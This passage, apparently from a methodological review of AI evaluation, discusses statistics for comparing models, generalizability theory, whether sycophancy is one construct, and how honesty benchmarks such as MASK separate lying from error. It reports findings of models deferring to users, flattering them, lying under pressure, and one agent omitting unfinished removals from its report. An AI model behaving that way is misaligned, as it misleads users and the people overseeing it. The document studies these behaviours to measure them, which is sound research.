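effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρx × ρy)

A correlation has to exceed about .31 to be statistically significant with 40 unrelated models, but about .54 if the 40 models come in eight families of five and so count as only 13.5. Adding models from the same families hardly helps, since 400 models in eight families of 50 would count as 16. Testing 16 families of five would raise the effective number to 27. A plan that calls for 60 independent models would need about 178 if they came in families of five. The loss is much smaller if models in the same family resemble each other on only one score. With within-family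 correlations of .7 for warmth and .1 for sycophancy, the 40 models count as about 31.

The formula is approximate when the true correlation is not zero, and it assumes that the families are unrelated, which is doubtful given distillation and shared training data. It also requires a within-family correlation estimated from the researchers' own scores. Published figures on how often models make the same mistakes measure something else, so they are not a substitute for this estimate.

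Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models share more errors if they have the same developer or base architecture, and also if they are individually accurate. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimated how strongly two models' scores would correlate across new draws of benchmark items. The median was .71 within 12 families, and the typical value was .50 between providers. The .71 describes how similarly a new draw of items affects two models' scores, so it is a different quantity from the .7 in the example. Two models from the same family could do badly on the same items and still differ greatly in how sycophantic they are.

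Yang and Chen's figures also depend on what they resampled. They fine-tuned five variants of one small model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 exam questions) and GSM8K (1,319 arithmetic problems). The correlation between variants was about .90 when they pooled all the items. It was .46 for the average of the two accuracies, which is the score a leaderboard would rank, because GSM8K has fewer items and so contributes 91% of the chance variation. The correlation rose to .92 when they resampled MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks instead of resampling single questions.

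Nearly all models can also share the same errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated .77 on average, compared with a typical .1 to .3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of about .65 among the errors of 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities, after limiting the influence of extreme items. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike, contrary to what Kim and colleagues found on other tasks. An error that all models share equally does not reduce the effective number of models, since it moves every score by the same amount. It matters more when the models act as judges, because averaging their judgments does not remove a mistake they all make.

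Some researchers remove near-duplicate models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, chose 114 models so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at .8 or more, though some pairs still correlated as high as .78. A multilevel model, which gives each family its own baseline, keeps models from the same family and estimates the relation between metrics across families separately from the relation within them. The within-family estimate is also useful because models that share a base model probably differ because of later training.

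Hardy and colleagues grouped models by contributor, which accounted for 8.6% of the variance in scores, more than architecture (4.2%) and type of deployment (1.9%) together. They treat the contributor as a stand-in for undocumented differences in data and training. After they adjusted for such influences and extracted a general ability factor, about 90% of the models in the top tenth of the ranking stayed there, but only one model stayed in the top 1%.

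### How many items, wordings and judges

Reliability, as defined so far, treats everything unrepeatable as one kind of noise. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach helped develop after the 1955 paper, divides that noise by source. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes the theory as a way to estimate how far a score from one set of conditions generalises to others the researcher would find equally acceptable. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the theory to benchmarks, with the AI system as the thing measured.

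Scores vary because models differ, but also because some items are harder, some prompt wordings draw out more agreement, and some judges are stricter. Items, prompts and judges can change the ranking of models only if they affect some models differently from others, which is called an interaction. Gupta and colleagues found an interaction in which moving a formatting instruction made one model give in more often and another less often.

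Comparing models requires only the relative error, which comes from interactions and noise. A claim such as "this model gives in less than 5% of the time" also depends on how strict the judge is and how hard the items are, so it requires the larger absolute error. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), for example, judges' overall strictness accounted for more than 94% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, at the default settings. Using the same judges for every model would cancel most of that variance when comparing models, but not when estimating one model's score.

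If every model answers every item in every wording and every judge scores every response, the relative error variance is

E = V(model × item)/items + V(model × wording)/wordings + V(model × judge)/judges + V(rest)/(items × wordings × judges)

where each V is a variance and the last term collects the remaining interactions and the noise. The generalizability coefficient, which is the reliability of the comparison, is V(model)/(V(model) + E). Researchers first run a study to estimate the variances, then use the formula to compare designs before paying for the full test. Suppose the variances are 10 for models, 60 for model × item, 2 each for model × wording and model × judge, and 120 for the rest.

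| Items | Wordings | Judges | Relative error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 13.0 | .43 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 5.8 | .63 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 | .71 |
| 63 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | .80 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 | 2.1 | .83 |

With one wording and one judge, the error cannot fall below 4, so no number of items raises the coefficient above .71. Three wordings and three judges reach .80 with 63 items, or 567 judgements per model, fewer than the 1,000 that one judge would make of 1,000 items. *Ask Which, Not How Good* describes running more items as the field's reflexive response to noise, and says it is futile against disagreement between judges about particular models. The three-judge result assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so judges that share mistakes will give a lower coefficient.

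A researcher can also treat the judge as fixed, meaning that no other judge is of interest. The model × judge variance then stops counting as error and the coefficient rises, but the score measures only "sycophancy according to GPT-4o". That may be enough for tracking one product over time, but not for a metric meant to measure sycophancy in general.

The variances are estimates, and the variance between models is the least certain, because a study with 20 models has only 19 degrees of freedom for it, however many items it uses. A study with one run per prompt cannot separate noise from the most complex interaction, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three. According to a textbook by the Stanford AIMS Lab, variability from prompts and annotators is often larger than the differences people claim to detect between models.

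### Choosing the models to test

A generalizability coefficient applies to a particular pool of models. If a researcher tests only the leading chat models and the variance between them is 3 instead of 10, the coefficient for the design with 63 items, three wordings and three judges falls from .80 to .55, even though the metric is the same.

Correlations shrink for the same reason. If the chosen models' warmth scores have u times the standard deviation found in the wider population, a correlation of r becomes

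r restricted = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

provided the relation is linear and equally scattered throughout. With half the spread, a correlation of .60 falls to .35. The researcher might then blame the metric for a failure that came from the choice of models.

Items can also restrict the range of scores. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 of nearly 21,000 items (8%) because every generative model they tested gave the same answer. Many of these were clear-cut safety cases. A harmful request that every model refuses cannot contribute to a correlation across models, although it may be worth keeping to catch a future model that complies. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) found saturated items and too few hard ones across 11 benchmarks. Making items harder only partly solves this, because an item that every model fails is as uninformative as one that every model passes. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that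 models of the time could not reliably answer, but *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) points out that overall accuracy obscures whether a benchmark's items meaningfully separate models.

Widening the pool is also risky, because tiny and very large models differ in almost everything. Hardy and colleagues found that a general ability that rises with model size accounted for much of the covariance between benchmarks. Once they had separated it out, instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the component specific to instruction following and lower on the component specific to MuSR, a test of what they call soft reasoning. Scores on the two tests could therefore correlate positively in a pool of mixed sizes and negatively among models of similar size. Researchers who predict a correlation need to specify the population of models it covers.

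*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) shows one way to cover a population of models: it takes one model from each interval of ability and adds a few from the top and bottom of the ranking. A study of sycophancy would also need to include models from many families. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) argues that general theories of language models need representative samples of models whose properties researchers can verify, and tests 41 open models from five families. For a correlation across models, 41 models in five equal families would count as only about nine independent models if the within-family correlations were .7.

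Developers also select which of their models to make public. Yang and Chen cite a report that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one comparison platform before a release and published the best. If developers choose the variants users approve of most, and users approve of both warmth and agreement, the published models will differ less in warmth and agreement than the full set of models developers trained. Researchers can avoid this selection by training their own variants and keeping all of them in the analysis.

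## Predicted relations for sycophancy

A network for sycophancy has to start by defining which behaviours the word covers. To work this out, Ye and colleagues read 70 papers on AI sycophancy and sorted the behaviours in them along two dimensions. The first is whether the model defers to the user's position (a claim or opinion) or flatters or comforts the user as a person. The second is whether it does so explicitly or implicitly (through framing, tone or omission). The table gives the number of papers that cover each kind of behaviour, and one paper can count in several cells.

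| | Position: facts and reasoning | Position: opinions and values | Person: traits and abilities | Person: feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

SycEval belongs in the cell with 44 papers. Only one paper covers implicit flattery of someone's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard for a weak essay.

The 106 experts in the survey, 47 of whom had written one of the reviewed papers, rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). They rated abandoning a correct answer after the user pushes back highest on average. They rated deferring to a position about equally sycophantic whether it was explicit (average 1.13) or implicit (1.20), but rated behaviour aimed at the person as more sycophantic when it was explicit (1.15) than when it was implicit (0.14, close to neutral).

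The average of all 106 experts' ratings had a reliability of .960, compared with .184 for a single expert's. Averaging produces this gap, since 106 raters with a reliability of .184 each give 106 × .184 / (1 + 105 × .184), or .960. The gap is therefore not evidence that the construct is fragmented, although Ye and colleagues treat it as such. The .184 is the informative figure, but it may be low partly because some experts give higher ratings to everything.

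### The network as a table of predictions

The predictions below concern the behaviours that most experts accept. They are proposals, and each comes with a result that would count against it.

| Topic | Prediction | Reason | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Models give up more right answers as objections get stronger. | Holding out against a displeased user is harder than agreeing. | The rate stays flat or falls. |
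| Confidence | Models move further toward a user who sounds surer. | Contradicting a confident person is a bigger snub. | Stated confidence makes no difference. |
| Source | A view moves the model more if the user holds it than if a stranger does. | Sycophancy is directed at the user. | Both move the model equally. |
| Evidence | Readiness to change an answer is separate from the ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. | Accepting a sound correction is not sycophantic. | One score predicts the other almost perfectly. |
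| Ignorance | Models give up answers they know, and scores relate only weakly to accuracy. | Not knowing is a different cause of changing an answer. | Scores closely follow accuracy. |
| Facets | Agreement, validation and praise correlate positively across models. | One tendency to please lies behind them all. | Reliable scores do not correlate. |
| Warmth | Warmer models are moderately more sycophantic. | Comfort and agreement both please, but a warm model can disagree kindly. | The correlation is near zero or near one. |
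| Approval | People prefer sycophantic responses, and training on their preferences raises scores. | Flattery is pleasant. | Preferred responses are no more sycophantic, or the training has no effect. |

The facets prediction applies only if sycophancy is one construct. Someone who thinks the word covers several constructs would predict correlations near zero.

### Pressure, confidence and who holds the view

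Fanous and colleagues found that models abandoned correct answers most often when the objection included an invented citation, the strongest of SycEval's four levels of objection. This fits the pressure prediction. But models corrected wrong answers most often after the simplest objection, possibly because "are you sure?" leads a model to redo the calculation.

When the objection follows the model's answer, SycEval's levels also differ in whether they name an alternative answer. Only the two stronger levels do, so comparing weak objections with strong ones mixes the effect of pressure with the effect of naming an answer. Gupta and colleagues found that for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, adding a named answer raised the share of responses that followed the user by 49.5 percentage points at the weakest level and 47.5 at the next, but by only a few points at the two strongest.

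The same flaw affects a result about timing. Fanous and colleagues reported more sycophancy on mathematics when the objection came before the model's answer (61.75%) than after it (56.52%). When Gupta and colleagues named an answer in both versions, the order reversed in three of their five test conditions. Because of this flaw, the timing result is not evidence for or against the idea that models defer to users.

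Data from ordinary use also fit the pressure prediction. According to Anthropic figures cited by Ye and colleagues, the company's model Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those in which the user did not. However, users may push back more on topics where a model's answers would be less stable even without pushback.

Testing the source prediction requires comparing the effect of the user's opinion with the effect of someone else's. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for probabilities, such as the chance that a negotiation would end in a deal or that most people would consider an action moral. One version of the prompt contained no opinion, another attributed an opinion to a named third person, and a third attributed it to the user. The paper measured shifts in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which moving from 1%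 to 2% is a bigger change than moving from 50% to 51%.

All six off-the-shelf models in the main comparison moved further when an opinion came from the user than when it came from a third person. The extra shift ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. These shifts would move a model from 50% to 52% and 76%, respectively. GPT-4o mini moved by 0.32 for the third person and by another 0.08 for the user. A test without the third person would have counted all 0.40 as sycophancy, although four fifths of it was a response to an opinion from anyone.

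Atwell and colleagues also varied the wording for one small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The extra shift for the user was 0.59 with "I think", 0.62 with "I believe" and 0.86 with "pretty sure". They meant this as a check on phrasing, but it is also a small test of the confidence prediction, and the results support that prediction. The total shift rose more steeply, from 0.48 to 1.11, but some of that rise is reasonable because a more confident speaker also offers better evidence.

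ELEPHANT tests the source prediction in another way. The benchmark builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the self-image a person wants to keep up in company. It measures validation, indirectness, framing and what Cheng and colleagues call moral sycophancy. For moral sycophancy, they took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault and used GPT-4o to retell each quarrel from the other party's side. A model's responses to a pair count as sycophantic if it tells both parties they did nothing wrong. On average, models did this for 48% of the pairs, from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini to 68% for Llama 3 8B.

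A model that is lenient toward everyone would also clear both parties. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompts in the third person to try to reduce sycophancy, which also helps test this explanation. If models cleared people because they were the user, the rate of clearing both parties should have dropped sharply. It went from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o, from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. The verdicts therefore look more like leniency than deference to the user. Validation of both sides fell much further, from 69% to 29% for GPT-4o, although validating a user's feelings is also harder when the user is not in the story.

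### Separating sycophancy from evidence and ignorance

A model that never changes its answer isn't sycophantic, but it has a different fault, which is that it fails to accept correct suggestions. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) therefore measures how well models accept correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones. The benchmark has 600 multiple-choice items and applies three kinds of pressure (doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion), each in three wordings. Among the seven assistants tested, changing answers readily did not by itself mean that a model could distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones.

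Suppose one model accepts 90% of correct suggestions and 60% of wrong ones, while another accepts 70% and 10%. The first accepts more suggestions of both kinds, but the second is twice as selective, with a gap of 60 percentage points between its two rates instead of 30. A single rate of changed answers would not show this difference in selectivity.

When there is no agreed right answer, Atwell and colleagues compare the model with its own stated probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance of a deal at 40%. It also says that one side would make an early concession 60% of the time if a deal were coming and 30% of the time if not. After learning of a concession, Bayes' rule requires it to say

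(.60 × .40) / (.60 × .40 + .30 × .60) = .24/.42, or about 57%.

The table compares two invented models that share these starting probabilities and hear various people predict a deal. The errors are distances from 57%.

| Who predicts a deal | Model A says | Model A's error | Model B says | Model B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 3 points | 45% | 12 points |
| A third person | 65% | 8 points | 48% | 9 points |
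| The user | 80% | 23 points | 60% | 3 points |

In log odds, Model A shifts by 0.21 when the opinion is attributed to a third person and by a further 0.77 when it is attributed to the user. Model B shifts by 0.12 and a further 0.49. Both models defer to the user by this measure, but deferring increases A's error and reduces B's, because B had reacted too little to the concession and the user's opinion happened to push it in the right direction. The size of the error is therefore a poor measure of sycophancy, though it indicates how much the sycophancy harms the model's reasoning.

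Atwell and colleagues report the same pattern in real models and count it as support for their hypothesis. Half of this result was guaranteed, because they looked at cases where the model had already overshot the Bayesian answer and then moved further in the same direction, which always increases the error. The result for models that undershoot is more informative, because a large enough shift could have carried them past the Bayesian answer.

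The baseline has two weaknesses. It includes the concession but not the opinion, so a model already at or above the Bayesian answer gets a larger error if it sensibly gives a little weight to someone's view. The comparison with a third person partly makes up for this. The baseline also defines "rational" as consistent with the models' own probabilities, which fit Bayes' rule badly even before anyone expresses an opinion, with typical errors between 20 and 45 percentage points.

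*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models gave in more often when their original answer was wrong, but also abandoned many correct answers. Appeals to authority made them give in more often in both cases. These results support the prediction that ignorance makes models easier to sway, and show why researchers should report the two cases separately.

Across models, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that resistance to wrong suggestions correlated only weakly with reasoning performance. Some of the best reasoners, including DeepSeek V3.2, became highly vulnerable when the wrong answer came with a plausible justification written by another model. This also fits the prediction, but the study measured the drop in accuracy, and a weak model can look resistant only because it has less accuracy to lose.

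### Whether agreement, validation and praise go together

The evidence so far concerns models that defer to a user's position. Syco-bench covers more ground with four tests:

- Picking sides: how much the model favours the user over a friend in an argument.
- Mirroring: how much the model's position depends on the user's.
- Attribution bias: how much more the model likes an idea when the user claims it than when someone else does.
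- Delusion acceptance: how far the model plays along with delusional statements.

Scores on Syco-bench's four tests correlate weakly across models, below .3 according to *PARROT* (2025), another sycophancy benchmark. Syco-bench offers two explanations, that the tests capture fairly independent aspects of sycophancy or that some of them fit the concept badly. Noise is a third possible explanation, since a true correlation of .5 would appear as .3 if each test had a reliability of .6. The weak correlations are evidence against treating the four scores as interchangeable, but they don't show which explanation is correct.

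ELEPHANT allows a closer look, because it scores the same dimensions on two kinds of material. The scores that Cheng and colleagues publish for 11 models give these correlations:

| Pair of dimensions | General advice | Posts whose writer was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Validation and indirectness | .11 | .70 |
| Validation and framing | .08 | .84 |
| Indirectness and framing | .93 | .35 |

On general advice, indirectness and framing correlate with each other but not strongly with validation. On the posts, validation correlates strongly with both. These measures therefore do not meet Campbell and Fiske's criterion that constructs should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method.

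Each dimension can also be correlated with itself across the two datasets. Models that were indirect on general advice also tended to be indirect on the posts (.85), and framing was fairly consistent too (.62). But validation on general advice correlated −.14 with validation on the posts, which correlated much more strongly with indirectness on general advice (.73). Validation therefore fails the most basic requirement for convergent validity, even though the same judge, GPT-4o, scored all the responses.

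Eleven models are too few to draw firm conclusions, and a single model can change a correlation substantially. Without Gemini, the .84 correlation falls to .23. Without Qwen, which validated the least on general advice and nearly the most on the posts, the −.14 correlation rises to .29, still low for two scores with the same name.

When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to validate less, its indirectness on general advice also fell by about half. Training the model to be less indirect removed most of its excess validation. This suggests that the two behaviors share a cause, but the training examples may have differed in both validation and indirectness, since blunt replies are usually less comforting too.

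Researchers can also intervene on the model's internal activity. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and sycophantic praise. To rule out ignorance, they used sums and simple facts that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. For each behaviour, they took the model's average activity over responses that showed it and subtracted the average over responses that did not. They then added the difference to the model's activity while it answered new questions, which is a form of steering.

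If one mechanism produced all three behaviours, steering one should have changed the others. In Qwen3 30B, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the model's layers, and the rates of the other two behaviours by at most 1.0 on average. Steering praise changed its rate by an average of 9.3 points and the others by at most 0.4. Steering was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9.

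The directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost the same in the early layers but nearly unrelated by layer 25. The model therefore represents the two kinds of agreement differently, even when the wording of the replies is similar. This is good support for separating sycophancy from accepting sound evidence.

The finding that agreement and praise can be steered independently is weaker evidence against a single tendency to please. It rules out a single mechanism that directly produces both, but not an earlier common cause. For example, training could strengthen both together in some models while leaving each separately adjustable. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested only agreement and praise, so their result does not extend to validation or framing.

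Praise needs its own metric in any case. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define excess praise as

excess = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

where the warranted amount depends on how good the user's contribution is and how well such a user would normally do. "Great job" for a simple sum is fine for a five-year-old and excessive for an engineer. To test the metric, they calculated how often it scored a response that people had labelled excessive above one that they had not. It did so 91.9% of the time, compared with 76.3% for earlier metrics of social sycophancy, where guessing would give 50%. Scores for validation and indirectness therefore carry some information about praise but are a poor substitute for measuring it.

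Two of the researchers labelled the responses and used some of those labels to tune the metric. When two experienced schoolteachers labelled responses independently, their agreement with the researchers averaged only κ = 0.454. The 91.9% therefore partly measures how well the metric reproduces one team's judgement. Overpraise also varied by topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of moral-reasoning responses and 0.3% of chemistry responses. This gap is wider than the range of overall rates across the four models (12.0% to 32.3%), so the mix of topics could easily change a ranking.

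### Warmth and trust in the eyes of readers

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* is the one source here that publishes a nomological network under that name. Its three studies with human raters had 877 participants in total. Each person read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The final scale has eight items in three groups:

- Uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning assumptions.
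- Obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please.
- Excitement, such as enthusiasm about the conversation.

In the second study, readers rated chatbots instructed to agree and flatter higher on the scale than chatbots instructed to challenge the user. The difference (d) was 2.32 standard deviations in that study and 1.57 in the third. The scale therefore passes an easy known-groups test, which checks whether a metric separates groups already known to differ.

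The network for the three facets is more interesting. Each cell gives the correlation in the second study and then in the third.

| Readers' rating of the chatbot | Whole scale | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | .32, .24 | .34, .34 | .09, −.06 | .45, .45 |
| Trust | −.08, −.11 | −.01, .02 | −.26, −.34 | .24, .25 |
| Intention to use | −.01, −.01 | .01, .07 | −.18, −.23 | .29, .32 |

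Readers trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more. These two relations nearly cancel out, so the total sycophancy score is almost unrelated to trust. A researcher who predicted that sycophancy lowers trust would find little support in the total score, even though the prediction is right about obsequiousness. The pattern appeared again in a new sample with different conversations, which makes it one of the better replicated results about sycophancy.

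All of these correlations describe readers' perceptions. Each reader rated the chatbot's sycophancy, empathy and trustworthiness after reading one conversation, so a general liking for the chatbot could affect every rating. Readers who saw more agreement also tended to see more empathy, but testing whether training a model to be warmer makes it abandon more correct answers requires an experiment. Readers may also notice flattery that the person being flattered would miss.

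The evidence that the scale measures one underlying construct is weaker than it looks. Uncritical agreement and obsequiousness correlated at .61 in the second study, but that figure pools the flattering chatbots with the challenging ones. The instructions raised both facets, which would produce a correlation even if they were otherwise unrelated. The correlation falls to about .22 after removing the difference between conditions, based on the published averages and standard deviations and assuming equal group sizes. The same calculation lowers the third study's correlation from .49 to about .27. The facets are therefore only loosely related among chatbots given the same instructions.

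Language models that applied the scale seem to have separated its facets even less clearly than human readers did. In the second study, human ratings of the two kinds of chatbot differed greatly in uncritical agreement (d = 2.17) but only modestly in excitement (d = 0.46). Ratings by GPT-4, Claude and Gemini differed greatly in both, with values for excitement between 3.56 and 3.72. Less noise in the models' ratings would increase every difference, but it would not bring the difference in excitement so close to the others. The models may have based their ratings of every item on one overall judgment of each chatbot.

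### Whether human approval produces sycophancy

Most of the surveyed experts accept the approval prediction, with 74.5% agreeing that users prefer sycophantic responses and 88.7% agreeing that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. Preference data modestly support the claim about what users prefer. In the advice queries that Cheng and colleagues examined, 38% of preferred responses were validating, compared with 33% of rejected ones, and 58% of preferred responses were indirect, compared with 54% of rejected ones. Framing did not differ significantly between the two groups.

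The prediction that preference training increases sycophancy had less support. Yang and colleagues tested three open models before and after preference training on SycEval, ELEPHANT and a third benchmark, which measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinions. Scores rose in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On the third benchmark, where 50% would be neutral, the base models already sided with the user about 72% of the time, and the final models did so 92% to 94% of the time. For OLMo 3, the largest rise on this benchmark, 11.7 points, came from a later training stage that rewards answers a program can check and does not use human preferences.

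One could defend the prediction by rejecting the auxiliary assumption that supervised fine-tuning is free of the influence of human approval. Other models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so human approval could have shaped those examples indirectly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If this defence is right, fine-tuning on replies written by people should raise the scores less. Until someone tests this, the results count against the claim that preference training is the main source, but not against the claim that people like being agreed with.

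The opinion benchmark also complicates the division between positions and persons. Between the base models and the fine-tuned ones, its scores rose along with ELEPHANT's, while SycEval's fell. Agreeing with an opinion therefore changed in the same direction as comforting a person and in the opposite direction from giving up a fact, although opinions and facts both count as positions. The experts treated factual and subjective positions alike when they judged what is sycophantic, but training seems to have affected the two differently. In SmolLM3, most of the rise on the opinion benchmark came during mid-training, an extra stage before supervised fine-tuning. Its SycEval score was 24.5% after mid-training and rose to 53.4% after supervised fine-tuning. Doubts about the base models' scores apply here too.

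### One construct, several constructs or poor metrics

Three conclusions could explain these results. Sycophancy may be one construct with facets, as intelligence has verbal and spatial facets. It may be several constructs that share a name. Or the metrics may be too poor to say. The explanations make different predictions for a study that measures each facet by two independent methods:

| Conclusion | Same facet, different methods | Different facets, different methods |
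|---|---|---|
| One construct with facets | High | Clearly positive but lower |
| Several constructs | High | Near zero |
| Poor metrics | Low | Uninterpretable |

There is already strong evidence that some sycophancy scores are poor metrics. ELEPHANT's validation scores disagree across two kinds of material, its moral score may measure leniency, and SycEval's levels of pressure differ in whether they name an answer. A weak correlation between such scores can show that sycophancy is several distinct things only if each score measures something.

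Poor metrics do not explain everything, however. Steering changed agreement and praise separately within the same model, and readers' trust fell with flattery but rose with enthusiasm. Both results would be surprising if the facets were interchangeable. The best evidence for a common cause is that training against validation also reduced indirectness, but both dimensions come from the same benchmark and the same judge. Sycophancy seems more likely to be several partly related constructs than a single one, though a weak general tendency to please remains possible.

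The best-supported part of the network concerns a narrow behaviour in which the model moves toward a view because the user holds it, by more than the evidence or the model's ignorance would explain. This shift depends on the source of the view, probably on how confidently it is stated, and only weakly on the model's reasoning ability. A metric for this behaviour needs a control that attributes the view to a third person, items the model answers correctly when nobody objects, and separate rates for right and wrong suggestions. Developers can score praise and validation separately. A combined "sycophancy score" would need evidence that its parts rise and fall together in models the metric's makers have not yet used.

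## Honesty as distinct from accuracy and capability

Honesty metrics have to separate lying from being mistaken, much as sycophancy metrics have to separate giving in to the user from not knowing the answer. A model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia may be lying or mistaken, and a test that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't show which.

### Belief, statement and truth

Honesty is whether a model says what it believes, while accuracy is whether its beliefs are true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat an answer as a model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes for a different one. This practical definition does not settle whether models have beliefs in the human sense.

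| | The model says "Canberra" (true) | The model says "Sydney" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| It holds that the capital is Canberra | Honest and accurate: it answers a plain quiz question. | Dishonest but accurate in belief: its instructions are to sell trips to "the capital, Sydney". |
| It holds that the capital is Sydney | Dishonest but true by luck: it repeats what a user insists on. | Honest but inaccurate: it answers the quiz with its mistaken belief. |
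| It has no settled belief | A lucky guess. | An unlucky guess. |

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that sincerely reports 95% confidence and is right half the time is honest but badly calibrated. Deception means misleading someone, which a model can do without saying anything false. In one test, an agent added songs to a playlist, abandoned the removals the user had also asked for, and then reported only the additions.

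If honesty is distinct from accuracy and capability, a good metric of it should meet three predictions:

1. Scores do not simply rise with general capability.
2. Scores fall when the model has an incentive to lie.
3. Scores stay put when only the model's knowledge changes.

### TruthfulQA and safetywashing

TruthfulQA, published in 2022, has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Developers often cited scores on it as evidence of honesty. At first, larger models did worse because they repeated misconceptions more often, but even larger models later reversed the trend.

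Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, standardised them, and extracted the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. This component captured about 71% of the variance, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then computed the Spearman (rank) correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

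TruthfulQA scores correlated .81 with capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues concluded that the benchmark mostly measures accuracy, and warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. More capable models tended to score as more sycophantic on a sycophancy benchmark, which correlated −.67 with capability (higher scores mean less sycophancy).

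Ren, Basart and colleagues describe the sycophancy benchmark's −.67 correlation with capability as low, which is odd because their capability benchmarks correlate with one another at .675 on average. The sycophancy benchmark is therefore related to capability about as strongly as those benchmarks are to one another, but in the opposite direction. The negative sign rules out safetywashing, since more capable models get worse scores, but it does not show that the metric is separate from capability. They do acknowledge that a low correlation is little indication of a benchmark's quality.

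### A contaminated metric or a true law

If an honesty metric correlates highly with capability, the metric may be responding directly to knowledge, or more capable models may really be more honest.

Capability can easily contaminate an honesty score. Suppose a test score is the share of answers a model knows multiplied by the share of those it states honestly. A model that knows 50% of the answers and states 90% of those honestly scores 45%, while a less honest model that knows 90% and states 60% of those honestly scores 54%.

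The Brier score is used to measure calibration, but its formula also rewards accuracy. It is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. On two-option questions, a model that assigns 50% to its answers and is right half the time scores .25, while one that assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time scores .09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets the better (lower) score because it is more accurate. In the *Safetywashing* data, Brier scores correlated .955 with accuracy across chat models, whereas a metric that isolates calibration error correlated .20.

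Where no formula settles the matter, researchers need evidence on which the two explanations disagree:

| Evidence | If the metric is contaminated | If capable models are more honest |
|---|---|---|
| Teach a model the facts behind the items and nothing else. | The score rises. | The score stays put. |
| Score only items whose answers the model knows. | The correlation with capability shrinks. | The correlation remains. |
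| Use a second honesty metric that does not reward knowledge. | It is unrelated to capability. | It also rises with capability. |

Both explanations can be partly true. Statistically adjusting the scores for capability cannot separate them, because the adjustment would remove any real relationship between honesty and capability along with the contamination.

The third kind of evidence, which MASK supplies, suggests that differences in knowledge contaminate TruthfulQA as a measure of honesty. This is to be expected, because a plain question puts little pressure on a model to lie, so most differences in the answers will come from what the models know.

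### How MASK separates lying from being wrong

MASK has 1,500 items, 500 of them kept private to detect models trained on the test. Each is built around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Testing a model takes three steps:

1. Ask about the proposition neutrally, three times. If it is a yes-or-no matter, also ask two related questions. Inconsistent answers count as "no belief".
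2. Present a pressure prompt, written by a person, in which telling the truth conflicts with another goal. The model might be working as a company's publicist, for instance.
3. Have a judge model extract the position taken in each answer, and compare them. A contradiction counts as a lie.

On some items the prompt supplies the facts, so the first step is unnecessary. Hand-assigned labels agreed with the automated results on 86.4% of a sample of 150. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had just lied, its answers matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. Models that valued honest outcomes more in hypothetical choices also lied less, with a correlation of about −.52.

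Ren and colleagues report results for 30 models, although their full table lists 32. No model in their main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, the Spearman correlation with training compute was .87 for accuracy and −.60 for honesty. This fits the prediction that honesty does not simply rise with capability, but the size and even the sign of the honesty correlation depend on how one scores unclear cases.

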